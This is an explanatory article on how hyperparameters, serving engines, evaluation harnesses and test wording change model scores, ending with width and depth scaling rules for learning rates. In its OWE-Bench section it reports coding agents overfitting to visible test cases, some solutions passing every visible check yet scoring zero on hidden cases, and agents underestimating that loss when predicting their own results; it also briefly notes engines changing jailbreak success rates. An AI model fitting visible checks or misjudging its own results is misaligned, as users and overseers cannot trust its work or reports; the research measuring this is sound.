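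Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of the networks by out-of-distribution accuracy looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next, so no choice was reliably best. Hyperparameters could still matter a lot where in-distribution accuracy is nearly equal, because ordinary validation can't separate good settings from bad ones there. Out-of-distribution accuracy never fell as in-distribution accuracy rose in their experiments, and in-distribution accuracy was the best single predictor available from the original data. Accuracy on a third dataset, also different from the training data, was a better predictor still. Other indicators were less dependable. Good calibration, meaning that a network's confidence matches its accuracy, went with higher out-of-distribution accuracy on wildlife camera photos but lower accuracy on the WILDS satellite photos.

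### When the line slopes downward

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on a version of the satellite photos in which the region partly predicted the label. They also corrupted labels with probability 0.5. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, width and architecture, and tested the networks on the original WILDS test set.

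Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower out-of-distribution accuracy. Without wrong labels, the two rose together. They also rose together, though less closely, when early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller widths kept the networks from fitting every label in the noisy data. So hyperparameters that control how closely a network fits its training data can determine whether higher in-distribution accuracy goes with higher or lower out-of-distribution accuracy. However, the noise level in this experiment was extreme, and the researchers had added the link between region and label themselves.

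The researchers explain the reversal with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features to get a score. Suppose it uses *k* features that have nothing to do with the right answer, and that the shift changes only those. Each adds a small push in the wrong direction. The pushes add up in proportion to *k*, while their random variation grows only with √*k*, so with enough irrelevant features an error is almost certain. For an example with a small enough score, the probability of an error is at least 1 − *e*<sup>−Γ</sup>, where Γ now stands for

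Γ = *k*(*τγ* − *C*/*k*)² / (2*σ*²*M*²)

Here *τ* and *M* are the smallest and largest sizes of the irrelevant weights, *γ* is the average push per unit of weight, *σ* limits the randomness of the shift, and *C* is the highest score of any example. If *τ* = *M* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.5, and *σ* = *C* = 1, the error probability is at least 12% for 25 irrelevant features, 89% for 50, and over 99.9% for 100.

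A network that fits wrong labels has to rely on irrelevant features, because the relevant ones predict the right label. More training data doesn't solve this if the share of wrong labels stays the same, since the network has more of them to fit. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with linear models, training on larger noisy datasets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

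### 3,000 vision transformers

Architecture hyperparameters can also affect accuracy on new data more than they affect the benchmark score. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 vision transformers, which process patches of an image as a language model processes tokens. The study drew 1,000 architectures from each of three size families and tested them on ImageNet and eight related datasets, including sketches, corrupted photos and computer-generated images.

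On average, accuracy within a family varied by 1.39 points on ImageNet and 3.80 points on the other datasets, with a maximum of 11.85. In the family of smallest networks, it varied by 1.06 points on ImageNet but by 9.79 on ImageNet-D, a set of generated images of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials. The best architectures for ImageNet at a given size were generally not the best on the new data. The differences between architectures also grew as the image corruptions became more severe.

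The embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each patch, was most strongly related to out-of-distribution accuracy. Depth had a much weaker relation, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.19, which means that the deeper of two networks was more accurate about 60% of the time. The correlations for the number of attention heads and the relative width of the layers between attention steps were only 0.07 and 0.09.

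Some of the embedding dimension's effect may come from size, because longer vectors require more parameters. Ho and colleagues found that the number of parameters alone predicted out-of-distribution accuracy better than any of the specialized training-free methods they tried. They did test the embedding dimension separately, by raising it from 768 to 840 in a standard vision transformer. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other unusual renderings, rose from 41.58% to 48.28%, while a standard network with three times as many parameters reached 44.33%. That is a surprisingly large gain for vectors 9% longer, and a single comparison isn't enough to establish it.

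The researchers also trained one large network per family and let each smaller architecture use part of its weights, instead of training the 3,000 networks separately. Differences between architectures might change if each had its own training run and learning rate. The relation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy elsewhere is weak partly because the networks compared had such similar ImageNet scores. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50's average accuracy fell by 50 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet. That is far more than the largest difference between architectures here, so even a good choice of architecture recovers only part of such a large loss.

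### Medical models at other hospitals

In medical research, external validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital or dataset not used to develop it. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019. In the 77 that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by an average of 6% on external data. Changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, but 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less. Kelly and colleagues suspect that studies with good results were more likely to be published, so the true losses may be larger.

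Tuning could explain some of this loss. At least 75% of the studies tuned their hyperparameters, and the median study had only 460 patients. If a fifth of those patients served as validation data, an accuracy of 90% would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Picking the best of 27 equally good configurations would then inflate the score by about 6 points if their errors were independent, or 2 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. A separate internal test set would prevent this inflation. The review doesn't separate the inflation from the effects of different scanners and patients, so we can't tell how much of the average loss came from tuning.

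Newer reviews suggest that performance can differ widely between sites even when the average is high. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 studies of models that diagnose lupus or its complications. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that a model detects, averaged 0.92 in the 20 studies with only internal tests and 0.90 in the nine with external ones. But the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new, similar study would fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99 for the external studies and from 0.56 to 0.99 for all 29. At a new hospital, such a model might therefore detect nearly every patient with the disease or only about a third of them.

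That interval is wide partly because it is based on so few studies. The two averages also come from different models, so the 0.02 difference between them doesn't measure any particular model's loss. Deep-learning models appeared more consistent, with a prediction interval of 0.85 to 0.97, compared with 0.44 to 0.99 for traditional methods. However, only two of the ten deep-learning studies used external data, so the narrower interval is weak evidence of how these models would perform at new hospitals.

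Testing the same model on both internal and external data is more informative, but rare. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, assessed 264 studies, only 20 of which used external data. Ten of those reported internal and external results that could be compared, and performance fell in eight of the ten. Among the six that reported accuracy, the change ranged from a loss of 29.0 points to a gain of 1.8. Another model's balanced accuracy, which gives patients and healthy people equal weight, fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%.

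The median accuracy was 95.3%, counting only the best model in each study, and most of the results came from internal tests. Pinto Neto and Pinho found somewhat higher accuracy in smaller studies, mainly in those that used internal cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts. This is consistent with the fact that picking the best model inflates accuracy most in small samples, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

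Other internal scores were too high because of leakage between training and test data. One neuroimaging study in the review reported about 67% accuracy when brain scans were split by person, and roughly 26 points more when they were split by slice, so that images of the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. Better hyperparameters can't recover those 26 points on new patients, because the model never had that accuracy on people it hadn't seen.

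### A sepsis model in routine use

Most external validation still uses stored records, so it doesn't test a model in daily clinical work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a 2021 evaluation of a model in routine use, the Epic sepsis model, which many hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in internal validation.

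The Epic model is a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a deep network, so this case doesn't measure how much accuracy deep networks lose in deployment. It does illustrate how a setting can affect performance after training, because the system gives an alert when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. A lower threshold would catch more cases but cause more false alarms, so the 67% depends partly on that choice. However, changing the threshold can't correct a model that gives high scores to the wrong patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected their 28 cases to illustrate failures of evaluation, so the list can't show how often deployed systems fall this far short.

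### Coding requests in users' words

Language models can perform worse when only the wording of a task changes. SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, gives a model a real bug report or feature request and uses automated tests to check its changes to the code. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared those task descriptions with 718 requests that people had sent to coding agents. The users' requests were much more casual, and 88% of them described only the problem or the desired feature, with at most minor additional details, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks.

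The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, leaving the code and the tests unchanged. These are the shares of tasks that seven models solved:

| Model | Original wording | Realistic wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 points |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
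| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

All seven models did worse, by an average of 6.4 points. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but it was within about a point of Qwen3.7 Plus both times, so the change in their order could be due to chance.

Missing information accounted for most of the loss. Stating what the program should do instead raised the success rate for bug fixes by 8 points, and explaining why the user wanted a new feature raised the rate for new features by up to 7. Steps for reproducing a bug did not measurably help, and a casual tone had only small effects that differed between models.

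Hyperparameters can't explain this loss, since Kim and colleagues compared each model with itself and changed only the request. Their test may overstate the loss in practice, because it gives the agent a single message, while a real user can answer the agent's questions or correct a wrong first attempt. The test also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026.

### Agents and hidden cases

A coding or engineering agent tests its work as it goes, so it can overfit to the examples it has. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Each of 14 models attempted every task eight times, with 4 to 18 hours per attempt. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result.

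On 21 of the tasks, the researchers scored each final solution both on the cases the agent had and on hidden ones. The three strongest models would have scored 64 on the visible cases but scored 48 on the hidden ones, a gap of −16 points. (Cole and colleagues subtract in the other direction, so their gaps are positive.) Across all 14 models the average loss was 18 points, and it depended on how the visible cases related to the hidden ones:

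| Visible cases | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 23.8 |

Much of the last figure comes from two tasks that required models to work on new machines or in new regions, where scores fell by 67 to 70 points. Without them, the average loss in that group was 9.0 points. In five of the nine tasks where both sets of cases were drawn in the same way, the loss was at most 3.1 points, which Cole's group compares to the small differences in Kaggle contests. But one in seven software solutions passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden cases.

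The models ranked in mostly the same order on the visible and hidden cases, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main exception was Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 35 points lower on the hidden cases and fell from fifth to eighth. In a task to turn technical drawings into 3D models, its best attempt reproduced two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 on two similar hidden parts.

When asked to predict their own results, agents also underestimated the loss, expecting to score 5.5 points lower on hidden cases than on visible ones. On two tasks, agents had one more hour to work, and some were told to test every change on the visible cases. Those told to test kept their earlier solution more often but scored no better than the others.

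This loss resembles the effect of tuning hyperparameters on a small validation set, because the agent keeps adjusting its solution to the same examples. In some tasks the agent has to train a network, so it actually does choose hyperparameters. The agents' own training may also contribute. Cole and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that rewarding models for passing visible tests could teach them to fit those tests. But no hyperparameter setting can add a machine or region that is missing from the visible cases.

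The time limit also affected the results, even when agents didn't reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design when the researchers told it that it had eight hours instead of four, although most of its eight-hour runs finished within four hours. An agent's benchmark score may therefore not hold for a user who sets a different limit on the same tasks.

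## How much do serving and evaluation settings change a trained model's results?

Serving and evaluation settings usually change a trained model's results by a few percentage points or less, but sometimes by tens of points, even though the weights stay the same. The largest changes come from settings that alter a language model's input or how software scores its answers. Tiny differences in arithmetic can also change the results, because the model generates one token at a time and each token depends on all the earlier ones.

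### How a model's outputs become text

The inference engine, the software that runs the model, divides every output logit by a setting called the temperature before the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 67%, 24% and 9%, as in the attention example. The first probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at a temperature of 2.

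The engine draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the engine would never draw the third token in the example.

At a temperature of 0, the engine always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, but the text may still differ between runs.

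### How rounding can change an answer

Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical text, because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, the 16-bit format FP16 can store only even whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the total is then 2,050. A logit is a sum of thousands of products, and the order in which a computer adds them can depend on the engine, the hardware and how many requests it processes together.

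Rounding errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Logits of 20.005 and 20 both become 20 in FP16, so the engine needs a rule for breaking the tie. If another engine picks the other token, the model generates every later token from different text.

Rounding is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, about 98% of 200-token answers stay the same, but only 37% of 10,000-token answers do.

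People also lower precision to save memory and time. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3-14B. The 4-bit version scored 0.7 points lower on the knowledge test MMLU, 0.6 higher on the mathematics test GSM8K, and 3.0 lower on the programming test HumanEval, a difference of only five problems out of 164. For a Mistral model, the 4-bit version scored higher on all three tests. One benchmark therefore isn't enough to check a compressed model, though these results don't show that 4-bit weights are generally worse at programming.

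### Five engines, one set of weights

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five popular inference engines with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding, FP16 weights, one request at a time and the same type of processor. These are the differences between the best and worst scores, in percentage points, on three of the benchmarks:

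| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 |

The first model is a small reasoning model trained on a larger model's outputs. It scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference, 73.54% with the engine LMDeploy and 61.87% with Ollama. The other three engines were within 0.23 points of the reference, so most of the 16.6-point spread comes from Ollama.

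Most of that loss came from default settings. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts that already had one. Removing the duplicate raised the distilled model's score by 7.35 points and Llama's by 8.34. LMDeploy added the same marker for the distilled model, and removing it closed nearly the whole gap to the reference.

Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Such a penalty typically divides a positive logit by 1.1, so a repeated token with a logit of 20 falls to 18.2 and ranks below an unpenalized token with a logit of 19. This suits mathematics poorly because solutions have to repeat the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised the distilled model's score by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67.

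For Llama, the two gains add up to almost exactly the gap between Ollama and the reference. For the distilled model, they add up to more than the gap, so the two problems probably overlap. Pape and colleagues fixed the problems one at a time, so we can't tell what fixing both would do.

The other cause is numerical drift. Many engines use prefix caching, which saves the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way. This splits the arithmetic into different pieces, which changes the rounding. Turning caching off raised the distilled model's GPQA score by 3.54 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp, another engine. LMDeploy broke exact ties arbitrarily, and making it follow the reference's rule lowered the same model's score by 3.54 points. No numerical change consistently raised or lowered scores.

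Random changes of this kind could account for much of the spread on GPQA, which has only 198 questions. Suppose switching engines changes whether the model is right on 40 of them, with gains and losses equally likely. The net change then has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 questions (3.2 percentage points). An engine that scores 4 points higher on GPQA may therefore have no lasting advantage.

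The order of the five models matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. In the exception, LMDeploy on GPQA, the distilled model led Qwen3 4B by one question instead of trailing by five. Most of these models' scores are far apart, which makes their order hard to change. At the top of a leaderboard, where models may differ by less than a point, the choice of engine could easily decide the order.

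The spread on GSM8K was about as large on another type of processor and at a temperature of 0.7. The engine also changed how often prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards succeeded against the distilled model, with success rates varying by 8.9 points between engines.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, estimated how much of the variation between setups comes from the serving software. They ran three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks. When they left every setup at its defaults, about 39% of the variation came from the software, and the rest came from random sampling and different default settings. The software's share includes differences in prompt handling as well as arithmetic. One setup, LangChain, used the same weights and engine as the reference but handled prompts differently, which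 moved Llama's scores by an average of 4.9 points.

### When the text changes but the score doesn't

A model's output can change even within one serving engine. Verma switched only the attention software, from FlashAttention to FlashInfer, which compute the same function in different ways. With greedy decoding on 256 GSM8K problems, the switch changed the output for 52% to 55% of problems with Qwen3-8B, 43% with a Mistral model and 39% with a Llama model. Repeating a run with the same attention software changed under 1% of Qwen3-8B's outputs.

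Qwen3-8B's answers to these problems average nearly 290 tokens. If every token were equally likely to change, a change in 55% of answers would correspond to about one changed token in 360, so near-ties can't be very rare.

Accuracy changed much less than the text. Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a difference of six problems, and Verma did not repeat the comparison on other problems. The evidence on prefix caching is better because Verma tested it on five separate sets of 200 problems with each of three models. Caching changed the text on 34% to 47% of prompts, but average accuracy moved by less than a percentage point in every model. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and about as many or more went from wrong to right.

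A benchmark score can stay the same while individual answers change. This doesn't affect comparisons of average accuracy, but it matters to someone who needs to reproduce a particular answer, for example to find out why a deployed model gave dangerous advice.

### The evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is the software that turns a model's outputs into a score. Even some settings that look trivial can decide whether a correct answer counts. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different limits on answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024, because the short limits cut off its working before it reached a result. Verma also scored one fixed set of answers using three different rules for finding the final number, and got 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%. The rule that gave the lowest score often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

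On multiple-choice tests, a harness can have the model write the letter of its answer, or it can compute the likelihood of each option as a continuation of the question and pick the highest. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations. In 24 of these, the models wrote their answers, with every combination of four prompt formats and six option orders. The other two used likelihoods.

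The model gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%, depending only on the configuration. Guessing would score 25%. To compare the settings, Parupudi changed one at a time and counted the questions a model got right every time:

| What changed | Questions always answered correctly, average of 12 models |
|---|---|
| Order of the options | 60% |
| Prompt format | 40% |
| Scoring method | 31% |
| All three | 11% |

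Scoring method had the largest effect even though it had only three variants, compared with six orders and four formats. However, the likelihood prompts also leave out the list of options, so the model can't compare them before answering. The 31% therefore reflects a different task as well as a different scoring method.

Some of the losses may also have little to do with knowledge. The harness allowed 8 tokens for a written answer and scored unparseable answers as wrong, so a model that began by explaining its reasoning could fail a question it would otherwise have got right. When the prompt labeled the options with digits instead of letters, no model scored above about 63%. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unparseable ones to future work.

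### Is the ranking an artifact of the harness?

Parupudi makes the stronger claim that the order of neighboring models on the leaderboard "is not in the data". Parupudi bases this on questions that are stable for a model, meaning the model gets them right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. Neighboring models practically tied on the questions that were stable for both, and almost all of the gap between them came from the other questions.

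I don't think this result supports the claim. The definition of a stable question gets stricter with every configuration added. If a model has a 95% chance of getting a question right in each configuration, independently, it has a 77% chance of getting it right in all five configurations but only a 26% chance in all 26. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both models in a pair.

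The definition can also produce a tie between models that clearly differ. Suppose that in each configuration, model A has a 90% chance of getting any given question right and model B has an 80% chance. A would lead by about 10 points in every configuration. But each model would get almost no questions wrong in all 26 configurations, so the only questions stable for both would be those that both always get right, and the models would tie on those.

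In the study, mixtral-8x7b beat llama3.2-3b in all 26 configurations, and by 8.2 points in the reference configuration. But the two tied on the questions that were stable for both models, so the method classified their ranking as a product of the harness.

Four models came first in at least one of the 26 configurations, but two of them won 24. Gemma4-31b won 16, typically by about 180 questions, and qwen3-14b won eight, typically by about 100. The other two models each won one likelihood configuration, one by a single question and the other by three.

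Gemma4-31b ranked first in all 12 configurations that used two of the letter formats, and qwen3-14b ranked first in all six that used digits. An evaluator who arbitrarily chose digits would therefore have named a different best model, and by a wide margin.

### Seeds and sampling in reasoning tests

Tests of mathematical reasoning often use a temperature above 0, so the model samples its output at random. The tests can also be very small. AIME'24, a popular set of competition problems, has only 30, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

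In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on AIME'24 and two other tests with 20 seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds was 5 to 15 points, and was largest on the small tests. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results.

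They recommend at least ten seeds for a test this small. In their later comparison, a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 28.7% over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points and therefore a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even with ten seeds each, the averages of two models with this much variation need to differ by roughly 4 points before the difference is convincing.

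This was enough to overturn some published gains. Several groups had trained the distilled model further with reinforcement learning. The reported gains for one set of these models, Open-RS, were 10 to 15 points on some tests, but the first Open-RS model averaged 28.9% on AIME'24, almost exactly the same as the original. DeepScaleR, another of the further-trained models, averaged 37.0%, a convincing improvement.

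Hochlehnert and colleagues also advise finding the best temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tests. This avoids handicapping a model with settings that suit another, but it is still tuning, so if someone picks the best of 11 temperatures by the model's score on 30 problems, part of that score will be luck.

### Who runs the model, and how consistently it answers

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model. Pape and colleagues found 51 hosting platforms and 28 routers, which pass each request to one of several hosts. A host can change its engine, numerical precision or prompt handling without telling customers. It also processes requests from different customers together in batches, which changes the rounding. In one of Verma's tests, gpt-oss-20b gave three or four different outputs for the same prompt as the other requests in its batch changed,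 even with greedy decoding.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and scores on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Part of this is probably chance. If each score was an average of ten seeds with a standard deviation of about 6 points, the highest and lowest of the five scores would typically differ by more than 4 points even if the choice of cluster had no effect. The experiment shows that the same weights can score differently on different machines, but the clusters were not commercial hosts, so it does not show how much results differ between companies that serve the same model.

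Repeated requests to the same service can also give different results. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning method and task 30 times. In some cases, scores varied as much at a temperature of 0 as at 0.7. By contrast, when Pape and colleagues ran engines themselves, one request at a time, most gave the same score on GSM8K with all 12 seeds. The variation at temperature 0 therefore depends on how a model is run and can be avoided.

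A single run can also rank two systems wrongly. On a question-answering task, Potatmitis and colleagues found that the best reasoning method beat its nearest competitor in 77% of paired runs. In a separate comparison of models, the best one beat its nearest competitor in 88%. If the scores vary independently and follow a bell curve, averaging five runs would raise the 77% to about 95%, and averaging two runs would raise the 88% to about the same level.

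Two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they answer each question. If both score 97% on a single try, one might always get the same 97% of questions right, while the other has a 97% chance of getting each question right on any try. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly five times in a row, the first model still scores 97%, but the second falls to about 86%. This difference matters when a business uses a model for the same task every day, but a leaderboard of single runs doesn't show it.

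### What a reproducible report must state

Many papers leave out the information needed to repeat their results. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran open-weight language models. Three quarters linked to code or a project page. Of the rest, only 36% named the inference engine.

A report on a model that the researchers run themselves should state:

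- the exact model file, its version and its numerical precision
- the engine and its version, the attention software, the caching settings and the hardware
- the full prompt as the model receives it, including any worked examples and the order of the options
- the temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and length limit, and how many answers reached the limit
- how the harness finds and scores an answer, and what it does with one it can't read
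- the number of runs, with the average and standard deviation of their scores

Researchers can't know every detail of how a hosted model is served, so Pape and colleagues ask them to report the host, the model's exact identifier, the date and every setting they sent. If requests go through a router, researchers should also report which host handled each request and whether the router retried it. Because a host may change its software at any time, Pape and colleagues recommend repeating important tests and treating the results as valid only for the date of the test.

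Researchers should choose the engine before they see any scores, because picking the one that gives the best result would inflate the score in the same way as privately testing many variants.

Publishing the result for each question makes comparisons between models much more precise, because overall percentages don't show how many questions only one model got right. If only model A is right on 30 questions and only model B is right on 18, A's lead is 12/√48, or 1.7 standard errors, regardless of how many questions both got right or both got wrong.

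The amount of detail needed depends on what someone wants to reproduce. Giving the settings and repeating the runs is usually enough to support a claim about average accuracy. An investigator who wants to recover one answer word for word also needs the contents of the cache and the other requests in the batch, and Verma warns that even a complete record can't guarantee identical text. Forcing more predictable arithmetic can also slow generation. In Pape and colleagues' tests with Qwen3 30B, the reference library produced about 12 tokens per second, while the fastest engine produced 137.

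## How can good settings be found without tuning the full-size network?

People can tune a small version of the network and use a scaling rule to convert its settings to the full size, a method called hyperparameter transfer. They can also tune several small networks and extrapolate the trend in their best settings to the full size. Both often get close to the best learning rate for the large network. The scaling rules for width are better supported than those for training length, for which published exponents differ widely.

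### Search methods and their cost

Grid search trains a network at every combination of a few chosen values. Random search draws each setting independently, which often makes better use of the same number of trials. In 25 runs, a grid of five learning rates and five weight decay strengths tests only five learning rates, while a random search tests 25.

Model-based search uses the results of finished trials to choose the next one. Bayesian optimization, the best-known kind, usually fits a Gaussian process to those results. This statistical model predicts the score at untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search then tries settings where the predicted score is good or the uncertainty is high.

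Early stopping saves time by ending weak trials. A search might train 27 configurations for one epoch each, then continue the best nine to a total of three epochs, the best three to nine epochs, and the best one to 27. This takes 81 epochs instead of the 729 needed to finish every trial.

But 81 epochs is still as much as three full runs, which is too much for someone with only enough compute to train the network once. Early results can also mislead. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,842 learning-rate schedules at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. A high rate makes more progress early in a run, but a low rate at the end reduces the loss, so judging trials early favors schedules that lower the rate too soon.

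The same group also had trouble with random and Bayesian search when they gave each part of a language model its own settings. Unless they carefully adjusted the search ranges by hand, either every random trial diverged or the ranges left out the best settings. Bayesian optimization often failed because the loss changes abruptly and in complicated ways at the border of stable training. A local search, which tries random changes to the best settings found so far, worked better but still took many trials, which is practical only on a small network.

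An AI agent can also run a search by reading the training logs and choosing each new configuration, but it still needs trial runs. It may overfit to the validation data, as the agents in OWE-Bench did to the cases they could see, so the settings it chooses need a separate test as much as those chosen by a person.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A hidden layer of width *n* computes each output as a sum over its *n* inputs:

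*h<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *W<sub>ij</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>*

With random initial weights of variance 1/*n*, the terms partly cancel, and the outputs stay the same size at any width.

The changes made by training don't cancel in this way. For one training example, the gradient for *W<sub>ij</sub>* is *g<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*, where *g<sub>i</sub>* is how fast the loss rises with *h<sub>i</sub>*. Adam's first step moves every weight by about *η*, the learning rate, against the sign of its gradient. For the same example, the output then changes by

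Δ*h<sub>i</sub>* = −*η* sign(*g<sub>i</sub>*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*x<sub>j</sub>*|

All the terms have the same sign, so the change grows in proportion to *n*. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, |*x<sub>j</sub>*| averages about 0.8. The outputs start at a size of about 1 in both networks. A learning rate of 0.01 then changes each output by about 2 at width 256 and by about 33 at width 4,096.

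Real batches contain many examples, so their updates align less closely with any one input. But Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, measured this alignment in transformers and found that it hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. The change in a layer's outputs should therefore still grow roughly in proportion to width.

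### The maximal update parameterization

Yang and Hu introduced the maximal update parameterization (μP) in 2021. It sets each layer's initialization and learning rate so that the layer's outputs and their change per step stay the same size as the network gets wider. It is called "maximal" because each layer's update should also contribute as much as it can without the total growing with width.

For hidden layers trained with Adam, this means dividing the learning rate by the increase in width. A rate of 0.01 tuned at width 256 becomes, at width 4,096,

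0.01 × 256/4,096 = 0.000625

In the example above, this brings the change in each output back to about 2.

The embedding layer looks up one vector for each token instead of summing over the width, so its learning rate stays at 0.01. The output layer sums over the width, so its learning rate falls as in the hidden layers. It also needs smaller initial weights, because training changes its inputs in directions that line up with those weights, so the changes add up instead of canceling.

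Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, list the rules for AdamW. For a network 16 times as wide, they are:

| Part | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | same | same | same |
| Hidden layers | divide by 16 | divide by 16 | multiply by 16 |
| Output layer | divide by 256 | divide by 16 | multiply by 16 |

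AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so the weight decay goes up to keep the product constant. μP also divides the attention logits by *d<sub>h</sub>*, the dimension of the query and key vectors, instead of by its square root, because queries and keys become more aligned during training.

Kalra and Barkeshli then tested which of these rules matter. Their ordinary network's learning rate already fell in proportion to width but was the same for every layer. The network differed from μP in the learning rates of the embedding and normalization layers, the initial output weights, and the attention scaling. They trained language models with all 16 combinations of these four differences and found that nearly all of μP's advantage came from the higher embedding rate. With that one change, the ordinary network transferred its learning rate about as well as μP did. Lowering the embedding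 rate in μP brought the instability back.

They also measured how much an error in the transferred learning rate harms performance as the network grows. Weight decay made the loss easier to predict from small models, but it made errors in the learning rate more harmful when the amount of data grew with the model. A transfer method can therefore look precise on small networks and still make a large one more sensitive to errors in the learning rate.

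### Depth and batch size

Because of a transformer's shortcut connections, the changes made by its *L* blocks accumulate. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, derive that the contribution of each block should shrink in proportion to depth:

*h* ← *h* + *F*(*h*)/*L*

This is the rule in CompleteP, a 2025 extension of μP. An older rule, Depth-μP, divides by √*L* instead, but the derivation supports that only for blocks with a single layer. Transformer blocks have several layers in a row, and a training step changes all of them at once. These changes multiply together to produce additional terms, and keeping those terms the right size requires the stricter rule.

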